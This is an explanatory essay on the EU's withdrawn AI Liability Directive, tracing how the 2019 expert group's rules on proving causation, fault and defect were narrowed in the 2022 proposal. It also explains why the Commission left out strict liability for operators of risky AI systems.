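# The EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the expert report behind it

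## The 2019 expert report and its rules on proof

The AI Liability Directive was a proposed European Union law on compensation for harm from artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, presented it in September 2022 and listed it for withdrawal in February 2025. Most of the proposal dealt with what an injured person would have to show in court and what a judge could assume when the relevant facts were held in a machine or a company's files. Part of this approach came from a report that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019.

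### What an injured person has to prove

In most European countries, victims ordinarily seek compensation from a stranger under fault-based liability, where the defendant pays only for acting wrongly, on purpose or through carelessness. The victim must prove damage of a kind the law compensates, such as an injury or a wrecked car. The victim must also prove fault, meaning that the defendant breached a duty of care (a standard of conduct meant to prevent damage), and that this breach caused the damage.

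If one of these facts stays unproven, the party with the burden of proof loses, and that is normally the victim. The standard of proof differs between countries. According to the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), courts in most continental systems require near certainty, or at least a high probability, while common law courts require only a probability above 50%. Under either standard the outcome is all or nothing, so a victim with overwhelming evidence of carelessness but slightly too little evidence of causation gets no compensation.

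Strict liability does not require fault. Many countries apply it to motor vehicles, so the victim has to show that the car was involved in the accident but not that the driver was careless. Wendehorst, in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, would reserve the term for liability that rests more or less on causation alone. Product liability falls between fault-based and strict liability. Under the Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 1985 and replaced in 2024, a producer is liable for a defective product even if nobody was careless, but under the 1985 rules the victim still had to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect.

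AI makes several of these things harder to prove at once. A system that has learned from data is opaque because it contains no readable list of instructions that an expert could check for the error. It is also autonomous, so there may be no human decision near the moment of harm that anyone could call careless. And many parties contribute to it, from the hardware maker to the suppliers of software, data and updates. The expert group gave the example of a smoke detector that fails to sound. If bad wiring is the cause, someone can open the detector and see the fault. If the firmware is the cause, someone has to analyse the code and its fit with the hardware, and if the code has since changed itself by learning, even that analysis may not show what went wrong.

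### Where the proof breaks down

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers from the Commission's in-house science service, follows three imaginary accidents up to the point where a court would have to decide. It makes the generous assumption that the defendant cooperates and that the victim's technical expert receives the documentation, the data and the logs (the machine's record of what it sensed and did).

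In the first accident, a street-cleaning robot runs into a colourful baby stroller in front of a similarly coloured advertising banner, slightly hurting the baby. The vision software may have mistaken the stroller for part of the banner. Vandals may have put stickers on the banner to confuse the robot, or someone may have jammed its sensors or hacked its controls. The vision failure could also stem from a recent update that made the robot ignore uncertain detections, or from a safety patch that the city never installed. An expert with access to the logs may find that the stroller is missing from the list of detected objects, and may be able to rule out jamming because the raw sensor data look normal. The expert can then suppose that the missed detection and the decision to drive on are connected, but this correlation doesn't rule out other explanations. The stroller's brake was off, so it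 may have rolled into the robot's path. The defendant may also be able to show that the same robot would have stopped in slightly different light.

In the second case, a delivery drone comes down in a garden, a child runs towards it, and the drone hits the child and then a parked car. How well an expert can explain the accident depends on the system's design. If the drone keeps separate records of the obstacles it detected, the route it planned and the commands it sent to its rotors, Fernández Llorca and colleagues think an expert could reconstruct the accident and offer good evidence of fault or defect. If a single learned model turns raw sensor input directly into rotor commands, there are no intermediate steps to inspect, and the expert may again have to rely on correlations. The third case, a school robot that adapts to the children it works with, adds the problem that a court may decide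 the provider could not have foreseen the learned behaviour.

The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, with no insurance scheme and no contract between victim and defendant, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often real claims would fail. They do make it plausible that access to evidence is only part of the problem, because a victim can have every file and still be unable to prove causation.

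### The expert group and its task

The Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in March 2018, with one formation on the Product Liability Directive and another on new technologies. According to Wendehorst, a member of the New Technologies Formation, stakeholders largely dominated the Product Liability Directive formation. The New Technologies Formation consisted mainly of academics, and only it published an official report. It had sixteen members and met ten times from June 2018 to May 2019.

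The Commission asked the expert group whether existing liability rules still suited technologies such as AI, advanced robotics and connected devices, and what to change if they did not. The experts could look beyond existing EU and national laws, but only at liability outside contract. They worked through use cases with technical specialists, including autonomous cars, smart homes, drones and healthcare applications. They concluded that national laws already gave victims at least basic protection, but that the features of the new technologies could make compensation harder to get in cases where it seemed justified. Some of their 34 numbered findings favoured strict liability for the operators of certain risky machines.

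The expert report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent Commission policy. According to Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the Commission official Dirk Staudenmayer told the European Parliament's legal affairs committee in January 2020 that the report was not the official line and that the Commission had no position yet. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published that February, still drew on the expert report.

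### Causation: the victim still proves it, with help

Finding 25 keeps the old rule. The victim should continue to prove what caused the harm, which the expert group defended as a matter of fairness to both sides. Finding 26 then allows courts to lighten that burden after weighing six factors:

- how likely it is that the technology at least contributed to the harm;
- how likely it is that the cause was either the technology or something else within the same sphere;
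- the risk of a known defect, even if its role in the accident is unclear;
- how far anyone can trace and understand the technology's processes afterwards;
- how far the data it collected and generated are accessible and comprehensible afterwards;
- the kind and degree of harm, both potential and actual.

Courts already make proof easier for some victims. The experts cite an English case of 1863 in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who did not have to prove the dealer's negligence, because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone inside has been careless. With prima facie evidence, the court uses general experience to fill a gap in the victim's proof, and the defendant can answer by proving a genuine possibility that things happened differently. Reversing the burden of proof helps the victim more, since the defendant has to disprove an element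 of the claim and loses if the matter stays uncertain.

The second factor is the least familiar. The experts illustrate it with a retailer's small delivery robot that injures a pedestrian. Nobody can tell which of six possible causes led to the injury. The experts gave no figures, so the percentages below are invented to show the reasoning.

| Possible cause | Invented probability | Attributable to the retailer? |
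|---|---|---|
| The robot was defective from the start | 20% | Yes, if the retailer answers for the machine it runs |
| The retailer failed to install a necessary update | 25% | Yes |
| An employee overloaded the robot | 20% | Yes |
| A hacker manipulated it | 15% | No |
| Teenagers jumped onto it | 12% | No |
| A roof tile fell on it | 8% | No |

A pedestrian who has to prove one particular cause loses everywhere in Europe, because the most likely cause has only a 25% probability. But the causes within the retailer's sphere have a combined probability of 65%, against 35% for the rest. In such a case the experts would require the retailer to prove that nothing within its sphere triggered the accident. The retailer might be able to prove this with camera footage of the teenagers.

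The outcome depends largely on which causes the court attributes to the retailer. The report does not say whether an original defect counts as the retailer's or only as the manufacturer's. If it counts only as the manufacturer's, the retailer's share drops to 45% and the argument against the retailer fails. The report also describes the threshold in two ways, once as a figure such as 50% and once as a likelihood that "significantly exceeds" that of all other causes. A share of 65% probably meets both tests, but at 52% the retailer could dispute the second. Even a pedestrian who wins on causation must also show fault, unless strict liability applies.

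### Missing logs and broken safety rules

Findings 20 to 23 deal with evidence that only the defendant's side can produce. The expert group wanted producers to build in logging if the records would typically be essential for finding out whether a risk of the technology had materialised, and if logging was proportionate given its cost, the danger and its effect on other people's rights. An autonomous car would need logging, but an AI-equipped doll would not, because it would have to record a child's conversations and the loss of privacy would outweigh any benefit. Logging would still have to comply with data protection and trade secret law.

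If the logs do not exist, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to them, the court applies a rebuttable presumption. It presumes the element of liability that the missing information would have served to prove, unless the defendant disproves it. The experts give the example of two autonomous cars that normally exchange radio signals to settle which enters a lane first. The cars collide, injuring the passenger of one, and the owner of the other refuses to disclose her car's data. The court then presumes that her car signalled the other to go first but went ahead anyway. If her car had never recorded this data, she would still have to compensate the victim, but could recover the money from the producer who left out the logging.

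The presumption covers only what the missing evidence would have shown. If a missing log would have shown only the car's speed, the presumption covers only speed, and the victim has to prove everything else in the usual way.

Under Finding 24, breaking a safety rule, including a cybersecurity rule, reverses the burden of proving causation, fault or the existence of a defect, or several of these, if the damage is of the kind the rule was meant to prevent. In the example, someone hacks a household's Wi-Fi in a way typical of security gaps in connected appliances, and the victim shows that their internet-connected kettle fell short of a legal cybersecurity standard. The kettle's producer then has to prove that the attacker came in through a different device. Without the reversal, the victim would have to trace the attack through the network, which few households could do.

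The experts also considered and rejected the reverse rule, under which a company that had complied with the safety rules would be presumed not to have been at fault or not to have caused the harm. It would not have helped victims who struggle with proof, and they thought it poorly suited to technologies that change faster than legislation. Providers have to watch the market and react to new threats sooner than any rulemaker can. Under the reverse rule, a producer that learned of a new kind of attack not yet covered by any rule could leave its product vulnerable and still benefit from the presumption in court.

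### Fault and defect

A victim who has proved that the technology caused the harm may still be unable to prove that anyone was careless. Finding 27 would reverse the burden of proving fault where it is disproportionately difficult and costly to establish the standard of care and its breach. If no statute specifies how closely a city must supervise its cleaning robots, for example, the victim has to persuade the court what level of supervision was required before showing that the city fell short of it. The expert group justified the reversal on the ground that a producer or operator can often prove the relevant facts much more easily than the victim. The change would have made little difference in some countries, since Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary and Slovakia, among others, already presume fault in general.

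Finding 15 applies the same idea to product liability. Once the victim has proved that the technology caused harm, the producer would have to show that the product was not defective if it is disproportionately difficult or costly to establish the expected level of safety or to prove that the product fell short of it.

Both findings would help the parents in the stroller case. The robot hit the stroller, and the city or the manufacturer would have to explain why that was neither carelessness nor a defect. But whether the stroller rolled into the robot is a question of causation, and the parents would have to rely on the looser balancing of finding 26 to answer it. Wendehorst later proposed a simpler rule for product liability, under which the victim would have to establish only an incident that might have something specifically to do with the AI, rather than a defect. An example is a cleaning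 robot that suddenly lunges at someone. Tripping over a robot that is switched off would not qualify.

### Would the rules have worked?

Legal scholars have criticised the proof rules as too weak and too vague to help victims much. The complaint about vagueness is largely right, because two reversals of the burden of proof depend on "disproportionate" difficulty or cost, and the experts did not specify how much would count. A victim would have to sue to find out whether the burden had shifted. This uncertainty conflicts with the experts' hope that a clear rule on fault would make outcomes more predictable.

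Critics also doubt that relief on one element helps much if the victim still has to prove the next. The report partly supports this doubt. It leaves the link between defect and damage to the six factors, so a victim who no longer has to prove the defect may still lose on causation. The experts saw this gap but chose a milder measure because they were wary of interfering with national court procedure. Their caution adds to the worry that each country would apply the advice differently. That worry is reasonable for finding 26, which the experts explicitly offered as guidance, but less so for finding 27, where they wanted a clear rule so that national laws would converge.

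The objection about logs is harder to answer, because a company can avoid the presumption by handing over data that only a paid specialist can interpret. For a small claim, the specialist may cost more than the damage. The expert group partly anticipated this. It wanted disclosure in a readable format, and it counted data that only specialists can understand as a reason to lighten the burden of proving causation. But the victim still has to pay for the analysis up front, an expense the group called a possible obstacle to suing. The example of the drone with a single learned model also suggests that, for some systems, even a specialist could learn little from the logs.

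Critics of the rule on safety requirements fairly point out that proving a product breaks a technical rule can itself be expensive, and the kettle example assumes that the victim can do it. A safety regulator's finding might provide that proof, though the experts did not base their rule on one. The critics' legal objection is weaker. They fear that the rule confuses safety regulation with liability, because a product that meets every requirement can still cause harm for which its producer should pay. The experts agreed that this can happen, which is one reason they refused to let compliance create a presumption in the company's favour. Their position on harmonised standards, the technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is less clear. They limited finding 24 to rules "adopted by the lawmaker" and excluded standards that merely develop in practice, and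 harmonised standards fall between the two.

The more basic disagreement is about whether the victim should have to prove causation at all. The critics would rather change the substance of liability, for example by presuming both defect and causation and letting the producer or operator contest them. They would also write separate rules for each class of technology, so that victims knew whom to sue. Their charge that the experts relied mainly on evidence rules is accurate except for the cases where the report supports strict liability. A drawback of the critics' approach is that lawmakers would need to study each kind of machine and its insurance market before writing the rule for it, and until then victims would have to rely on existing law.

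## How disclosure orders and the presumption of causality would have worked

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) dealt with evidence in compensation claims that national law already allowed, and would not have created new grounds for claiming. It would have let courts order a company to hand over evidence about certain AI systems, and presume part of the causal chain between a company's fault and the harm.

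### Which claims the proposal covered

The rules would have applied only to fault-based claims outside contract. The victim could be a person or a company, and the damage could be anything that national law compensates, including discrimination and breaches of privacy in countries that allow such claims. Each country would have kept its own definition of fault and standard of proof. The proposal set only a minimum level of help for claimants, an approach that EU lawyers call minimum harmonisation. A country could have gone further, for instance by keeping a rule that reverses the burden of proof.

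Both tools relied on the AI Act, the EU regulation that sets safety and transparency requirements for AI but gives victims no claim to compensation. The Act was still a draft in 2022. Its strictest requirements apply to certain categories of AI systems, which it calls high-risk, and it divides duties between the provider, which develops or markets a system, and the user.

The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2022) gives recruitment software as an example of a system about which victims could obtain evidence. To extend that example, suppose an employer buys software that scores job applications and automatically rejects everyone below a threshold. A woman who meets all the stated requirements is rejected within minutes. She later learns that men with similar CVs got interviews, and she suspects that the software was trained on the records of a mostly male workforce. The software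 company is the provider and the employer is the user.

To win against the software company, she has to establish a chain:

inadequate training data → low score → lost chance of the job

The presumption of causality would have covered only the link between the company's fault and the AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove the fault, the damage, and that the output caused the damage.

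Claimants would struggle to prove that flawed training data caused an AI system's output, because software trained on better data might have produced the same output. *The European AI Liability Directives* (Hacker, 2022) gives the example of a female bank customer whom face recognition software mistakes for a robber. Women appeared in only 25% of the training images, but even a good model makes some errors, so she can't show that balanced data would have prevented the mistake.

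### Getting the evidence

Under Article 3, the applicant would first have to ask the companies for the evidence, such as the make-up of the training data and the record of how the software scored her. If they refused, she could ask a court to order disclosure, but the refusal would not create a presumption against them. Under EU discrimination law, by contrast, a refusal to provide information can count as one factor in a preliminary case of discrimination. Hacker finds the milder rule justified because the applicant could eventually get the information through a court order.

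She could ask for that order before filing a claim for damages, but she would need facts and evidence that made the claim plausible. The proposal did not define "plausible". *AI Liability*, a brief from the think tank cep (Kullas and Harta, 2024), points to a similar test in German competition law, where the Federal Court of Justice required a certain probability based on concrete evidence, but not an overwhelming one. By that standard, her qualifications and the men's interviews might be enough, while a rejection email alone probably would not be.

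The court could order only what was necessary and proportionate to support the claim. The applicant might receive a breakdown of the training data by sex and the results of any bias tests, but she would be unlikely to get the whole data set. If the material contained trade secrets, the court would have to weigh the company's interest in secrecy, and it could restrict who saw the documents or attended the hearing. The company could also challenge the order.

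If she had sued only the employer, the court could still order the software company to disclose evidence, but only after she had made all proportionate attempts to get it from the employer. A claimant could also ask the court to have evidence preserved, which would matter if a company routinely deleted its logs.

If a defendant disobeyed a disclosure order, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. For example, if the software company withheld its training records, the court would presume that it had broken the AI Act's rules on data quality unless the company showed otherwise. As Article 3 was worded, the presumption applied only to a defendant in a claim for damages, not to a third party or a company that ignored an order before any lawsuit. To get the presumption against such a company, the applicant would have to sue it and obtain an order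 in that lawsuit.

Some companies might prefer the presumption to disclosure. Varošanec and Vellinga (2023) warn in *Proposed AI Liability Directive* that a defendant could choose to pay compensation to keep its trade secrets, and any flaws in its system, hidden. This seems most likely where the claim is small and the secret is valuable. The applicant might not mind, since she would get her money, but other applicants would learn nothing about the software that had rejected them.

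### From the breach to the output

Article 4 would have required a court to presume the link between fault and output if three conditions held:

- the claimant had proved, or the court had presumed under Article 3, that the defendant breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred;
- it was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach had influenced the AI system's output or its failure to produce one;
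- the claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage.

The first two conditions exclude breaches that have little to do with the accident. A provider's failure to file documents with an authority would not support the presumption in a claim for physical injury. But the European Commission thought it reasonably likely that a breach had influenced the output if a user ran a system outside its permitted area and the damage happened there.

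For providers of high-risk systems, only five kinds of breach could have triggered the presumption of causality. They concerned the quality of training and testing data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and prompt corrective action. The court would also have had to consider the provider's risk management. Failure to keep logs was not one of the five, although the AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. Disclosure orders covered only evidence at a company's disposal, so a provider that had never kept logs might have avoided both presumptions. Hacker proposed closing this gap by extending disclosure to evidence that a company was legally required to have, even if it had to create the documents afterwards.

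For users, the list of duties was open. The applicant could rely on the employer's failure to follow the instructions for use, to monitor the software or to suspend it where appropriate, or on its use of input data irrelevant to the software's purpose. She could also rely on other duties of care in EU or national law. In the Council of the European Union's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), which contains comments from national governments, Belgium asked why only providers had a closed list. One reason, given in the proposal's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), is that the AI Act was to harmonise the requirements for providers fully but leave room for additional national duties on users.

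Suppose the applicant obtains the records and an expert persuades the court that the training data broke the AI Act's rules. A shortage of women's applications in the data is reasonably likely to have influenced her score, so the second condition is not hard to meet. The third may be harder. She can easily connect the score to the rejection because the software rejects people automatically. But if she claims lost wages, the company can answer that she might not have got the job anyway. Hacker expects the third condition to be the easiest to prove, which is convincing for a customer whose bank has frozen her account but less so for one applicant among hundreds.

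If she succeeded, the court would presume that the inadequate data led to her low score. The software company could rebut this by retraining the software on balanced data and showing that she still scored below the threshold. The presumption would help her because the company, rather than she, would have to pay for that experiment.

The presumption had several exceptions. For a high-risk system, it did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably access enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link herself. The Commission saw this as a reward for openness, but it would also be a risk for the claimant, because a company that had disclosed everything could argue that she no longer needed the presumption. She could reply that the exception also required accessible expertise, and that she could not afford an expert.

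For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the causal link. Defendants who were private individuals would have had further protection. Someone who started a robot mower as intended would not have faced the presumption, but might have if they had ignored the instructions and set it to run in an unsuitable place.

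### When a person makes the decision

Recital 15 excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a human then made the decision that caused the damage. Suppose software finds no tumour on a patient's scan, the doctor considers the scan, agrees and sends the patient home, and the cancer spreads. The patient could still sue the doctor under ordinary national law, but neither the disclosure rules nor the presumption would help. The European Commission reasoned that the damage in such cases could be traced to a human act, so causation would be no harder to prove than in a case without AI.

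This works for the claim against the doctor, but less well if the company that trained the software was at fault. The patient would then have to explain why the software missed the tumour, which is the difficulty the proposal was meant to ease. The exclusion could also be easy to exploit. If the employer in the recruitment case had an assistant approve each rejection without reading the application, the employer could argue that a human made the decision. Belgium, quoting Hacker, objected that the recital invited companies to have people rubber-stamp AI output, and wanted the proposal to cover both situations.

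Courts might have prevented the most obvious abuse, in which a provider escapes the rules simply by telling users to treat its output as advice. Kullas and Harta point to a 2023 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself, because the score played a determining role in what the bank then decided. That ruling interpreted data protection law, so it would not have bound courts applying the proposal, but they could have reasoned by analogy. On that test, the output would probably have counted as the decision in the case of the employer's assistant, but not in the case of the doctor who examined the scan. Many cases in between, such as a hurried doctor who nearly always agrees with the software, would have remained uncertain.

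### What remained of the experts' rules

The Commission adopted the expert group's starting point that the victim must prove causation. It narrowed most of the measures the experts had recommended to make proof easier for victims, and dropped their proposal to reverse the burden of proof on fault.

| Question | Expert group, 2019 | 2022 proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove causation at the outset? | The victim | The victim | Survived |
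| When does proof of causation become easier? | After the court weighs six factors | When three conditions hold, and only for the link from fault to output | Narrowed |
| What follows from missing evidence? | A presumption of whatever the evidence would have proved, even if the logs never existed | A presumption of a breach of duty, if a defendant disobeys an order about a high-risk system | Narrowed |
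| What follows from a broken safety rule? | The defendant may have to disprove causation, fault or a defect | A presumption of the link from the breach to the output, under the three conditions | Narrowed |
| Must the defendant disprove fault if proof is too difficult and costly? | Yes | No | Dropped |

Claimants would also have gained on causation, because the proposal would have obliged courts to apply the presumption once its conditions held, whereas the experts offered their six factors as guidance. But the proposal dropped the experts' idea of adding up all the possible causes within a company's sphere. In their delivery robot example, the pedestrian would have had to prove a particular breach, such as a missed update, before the presumption could apply. The presumption would not have helped the parents in the stroller case establish whether the stroller rolled into the robot, because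 that question concerns the link from output to damage.

The European Commission said it had chosen rebuttable presumptions as the least interventionist tool, and that reversing the burden of proof might expose companies to higher liability risks and hamper innovation. Its public consultation had drawn 233 responses. Consumer organisations, citizens and academic institutions overwhelmingly wanted EU action to ease the burden of proof. Businesses warned against shifting the burden completely, but some, particularly smaller firms, supported easing it.

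The presumption of causality was closer to a reversal of the burden of proof than the Commission's explanation suggests. Once it applied, the defendant would have had to disprove the causal link, and the French government described Article 4 as moving the burden of proving causation to the defendant. The proposal made a clearer concession to business on fault, where the claimant would have received no help unless the defendant disobeyed a court order.

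### The July 2024 update

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), an updated text for national governments, adapted the proposal to the final AI Act. It replaced "user" with "deployer" and renumbered the references. It also added that deployers' input data had to be sufficiently representative as well as relevant, and it listed failure to monitor or suspend a system as a separate breach. The disclosure procedure and the three conditions for the presumption stayed the same.

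Belgium doubted that the monitoring rule would help victims much. Monitoring usually begins after a system has produced an output, so a deployer could easily show that better monitoring would not have changed that output. This argument is persuasive for a single accident, but less so for recruitment software that runs for months. If the employer noticed in the first week that the software was rejecting nearly every woman and left it running, someone rejected in the third week could plausibly blame the employer's failure to suspend it.

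France noted that the disclosure rule still did not cover providers of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risk, even though the final AI Act had placed new duties on them. If the recruitment software relied on another company's general-purpose model, the applicant might have been unable to get a disclosure order against that company.

### Objections to the proof rules

A victim who doesn't know that an AI system was involved can't use any of these rules. Ziosi, Mökander and colleagues (2023), in *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD)*, argue that people first need ways to find out that an algorithm has harmed or discriminated against them, and that the proposal favoured disclosure about high-risk systems over helping people learn this. The applicant in the example was lucky to hear about the men's interviews. Most rejected applicants would have nothing to compare their result with,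 so they would have no plausible claim to bring to court.

Even after obtaining the evidence, the claimant would have had to prove fault. Hacker points out that the presumption would have saved her from paying for an expert on causation, but she would still have had to pay for one to prove the breach of the AI Act. The AI Act's documentation is written for specialists, so the objection to the expert report's rule on logs applies here too. Hacker wanted companies to provide information that a lawyer experienced in technology cases could understand.

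The European Commission aimed only to give victims of AI the same protection as other victims, who also have to prove fault. That would justify requiring proof of fault if it were no harder to prove when AI is involved, but the Commission's recitals acknowledged that claimants might find it difficult in practice to prove a provider's breach of the AI Act. Disclosure would have eased that difficulty much more for people who could pay for an expert than for those who couldn't.

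Hacker thought the biggest problem with the procedure was that it limited disclosure to high-risk systems. The Commission wanted to spare other companies from documenting their systems as thoroughly as the AI Act requires for high-risk ones. A narrower rule could have achieved this, since Article 3 already covered only evidence that a company had. The companion proposal on product liability also allowed disclosure about systems of any risk level, so many developers would have faced such orders anyway. Kullas and Harta also thought extending disclosure to other systems was worth considering. Denmark instead wanted the whole directive to cover only high-risk systems, partly to reduce its overlap with product liability law.

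Kullas and Harta also give companies two reasons to worry. A competitor could use a disclosure request to learn about a rival's product, at less financial risk than a full lawsuit. Also, only the defendant's side had to disclose evidence, even though a defendant who relied on the exception for accessible evidence had to prove what the claimant could obtain. The second complaint is strong, because the claimant knows far better than the defendant what evidence and expertise she can get. The first is weaker, since a competitor would still need a plausible claim for damages and the court could protect trade secrets. Hacker would keep the plausibility test for competitors, but let other claimants obtain disclosure by showing damage and the involvement of an AI system. That seems a better way to separate competitors from other claimants than one undefined test for everyone.

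The law firm Hogan Lovells expected national courts to interpret terms such as "excessively difficult" differently, which would have undermined the legal certainty the Commission wanted. The benefits would also have varied between countries. According to government comments published by the Council of the European Union, French judges could already order evidence before a trial, whereas Belgium had no such procedure for a person who had not yet sued. Belgium thought the system was too complicated for the help it would give victims, and Czechia wanted Article 4 considerably simplified.

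Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, criticises the two liability directives together for focusing on material harm and neglecting harms such as bias and financial loss. This is less true of the 2022 proposal, which followed national law on what counts as damage. But its help with discrimination was uncertain because, as Czechia's question showed, it was unclear whether liability for discrimination is fault-based or strict. If it is strict, the proposal would not have covered the rejected applicant's claim, even though the Commission had used AI recruitment to explain how victims would benefit.

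## Why the proposal left out strict liability

Under the 2022 proposal, a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot would usually have had to prove that someone was careless. The expert group and the European Parliament had both wanted to make the operators of certain machines strictly liable, so that such victims would not have to prove this. The Commission considered the idea and postponed it.

### What the experts and Parliament wanted

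In finding 9, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies supported strict liability for technologies that, for example, operate in non-private places and may typically cause significant harm. That description would cover a robot sweeping a shopping street but not a robot vacuum cleaner in someone's living room. Under finding 10, liability would fall on the operator, the person who controls the technology's risk and benefits from running it.

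A machine may have two operators. The retailer that sends out a delivery robot is the frontend operator, because it decides when to use the robot and profits from the deliveries. If another company runs the navigation service and keeps changing how the robot finds its way, that company is the backend operator. Under finding 11, whichever operator has more control over the risk would be strictly liable. That is fair to the operators, but an injured pedestrian could hardly know which one to sue. The experts said in finding 12 that lawmakers might have to rethink existing defences to strict liability, because many assume that a human is in control.

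The experts did not want compulsory insurance for every operator. Under finding 33, the case for it is stronger when the possible harm is more frequent or severe and the operator is less likely to be able to pay victims itself. A start-up with a fleet of heavy drones and little capital would be a stronger candidate than a large city with a few cleaning robots.

The European Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation, but it can ask the Commission to do so. It did this in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, a resolution with a draft regulation attached. It adopted the resolution on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

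The draft would have made operators of "high-risk" AI systems strictly liable. Parliament used this term before the Commission had proposed the AI Act, and defined it differently. In the draft, it meant autonomous systems with a significant potential to cause random harm beyond what people can reasonably expect. An annex would have listed these systems, and the Commission would have reviewed the list at least every six months. Operators could not have escaped liability by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted on its own. Only force majeure, an extraordinary event outside anyone's control, would have excused them.

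Parliament also wanted frontend and backend operators to be jointly liable, which addressed the pedestrian's problem of whom to sue. A victim could have claimed the full sum from either, and the operators would then have divided the cost according to their degree of control. Backend operators already covered by the Product Liability Directive would have stayed under that law.

In return, the draft capped what operators could owe at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for damage to property or for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable financial loss. Each cap applied to all the victims of one incident together. If a drone fell into a crowd and injured four people, each with medical costs and lost earnings totalling €1 million, each would have received €500,000. Operators would have had to carry insurance up to these amounts.

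For all other AI systems, the European Parliament wanted courts to presume the operator was at fault. An operator could have rebutted the presumption by proving, for instance, that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into service properly, monitored it and installed every update.

### The Commission's evidence

The Commission's public consultation ran from October 2021 to January 2022. The 233 responses came from 21 member states and some countries outside the EU. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), 95 came from individual citizens and 92 from companies or business associations. The Commission asked about two kinds of EU-wide strict liability for certain AI systems. Full harmonisation would set the same rule in every country, while minimum harmonisation would allow stricter national rules. Respondents could support both.

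| Respondents | Full harmonisation | Minimum harmonisation |
|---|---|---|
| EU citizens | 68 of 88 in favour | 47 of 88 in favour |
| Consumer organisations | None of 7 in favour | 4 of 7 in favour |
| Businesses | 28 of 84 in favour, 35 against | 12 of 84 in favour, 59 against |

Academic institutions and NGOs supported one form of strict liability or the other. Small firms were more supportive of it than businesses as a whole. Almost all of the nine small firms that responded individually approved of it, and associations representing mainly small firms were evenly split.

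The European Commission concluded that a clear majority of businesses opposed strict liability. A clear majority did oppose it under minimum harmonisation, which the Commission planned to use, but fewer than half opposed a uniform rule. Much of their objection may have been to having 27 different versions of strict liability. However, nine small firms are too few to say much about small firms in general, and respondents to a consultation on liability law are not a representative sample.

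The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) opens with a 2020 survey of European companies. Among those that planned to use AI but had not yet started, liability was the leading external obstacle, at 43%. This is decent evidence that liability worried companies, but not of which rule they would have preferred. Strict liability would add to the worries of a company that feared having to pay, but it might reassure one that feared not knowing when it would have to pay.

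The economic estimates are less reliable. In a study for the Commission, the consultancy Deloitte estimated that EU rules on AI liability would raise the production value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7%. But both packages Deloitte modelled combined easier proof with strict liability, whereas the Commission proposed easier proof alone.

The Commission still applied the 5% figure to the share of the EU's 2025 AI market that it estimated would suffer from unclear or differing liability rules, which gave €500 million to €1.1 billion in added market value. That implies an affected market of about €10 billion to €22 billion. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) acknowledged that there was not enough data to quantify the effects properly, because most of the products were not yet on the market.

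The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, asked the Commission to be more open about the mismatch with Deloitte's model. The Commission replied that most of the benefit came from legal certainty and more uniform rules, which easier proof would also bring, and that strict liability would have applied to only a few technologies anyway. This is plausible, but it means the benefit of the actual proposal was an educated guess. The main economic study behind the proposal also did not support the idea that strict liability would cost more than it was worth, because Deloitte had found that the savings from clearer rules would outweigh the moderate costs of complying with the combined package.

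### Three options and a tie

The impact assessment compared three options:

1. easier proof for victims, through disclosure and rebuttable presumptions;
2. the same measures, plus strict liability for professional operators of certain high-risk technologies, possibly with compulsory insurance;
3. the same measures as option 1, plus a later review of whether to add strict liability and compulsory insurance.

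Option 2 was narrower than Parliament's draft because it left out consumers who operate AI systems. A technical annex would have listed the products and services it covered. The Commission suggested including autonomous vehicles and drones, but thought stationary robots in closed-off workplaces probably didn't belong on the list. It had already rejected strict liability for all AI systems because it thought this would burden harmless uses and often treat victims of AI better than victims of other technologies.

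The European Commission scored each option out of five on six criteria. Options 1 and 3 got 24 points and option 2 got 21, because it scored one point lower on legal certainty, coherence with existing law and proportionality. All three got four points for compensating victims, although the Commission acknowledged in the accompanying text that strict liability could work even better for them. An extra point there would still have left option 2 last, with 22, but the ranking depends on small differences in officials' judgement.

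Options 1 and 3 scored equally because the Regulatory Scrutiny Board had insisted on it, pointing out that they contained the same rules at the outset. The 2022 proposal nevertheless describes option 3 as the highest-ranked. The Commission chose option 3 largely for political reasons. That option's review clause allowed the Commission to include Parliament's main request in the law without acting on it yet, and to offer something to the citizens and consumer organisations that had asked for strict liability.

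### How good were the reasons?

The 2022 proposal gives two reasons for leaving out strict liability: national legal traditions differ, and the products that might justify it were not yet widely available. The impact assessment adds doubts about its proportionality and its effect on businesses.

The first reason is the weakest. Every member state already had some form of strict liability, but its scope varied widely. Those differences make a common rule harder to agree on, but the Commission also used differences between national laws as its main argument for EU action. Under option 2, countries could have kept stricter rules, and those that already applied strict liability to cars would have had little to change. The Commission predicted resistance from governments but acknowledged that most had not taken a firm position.

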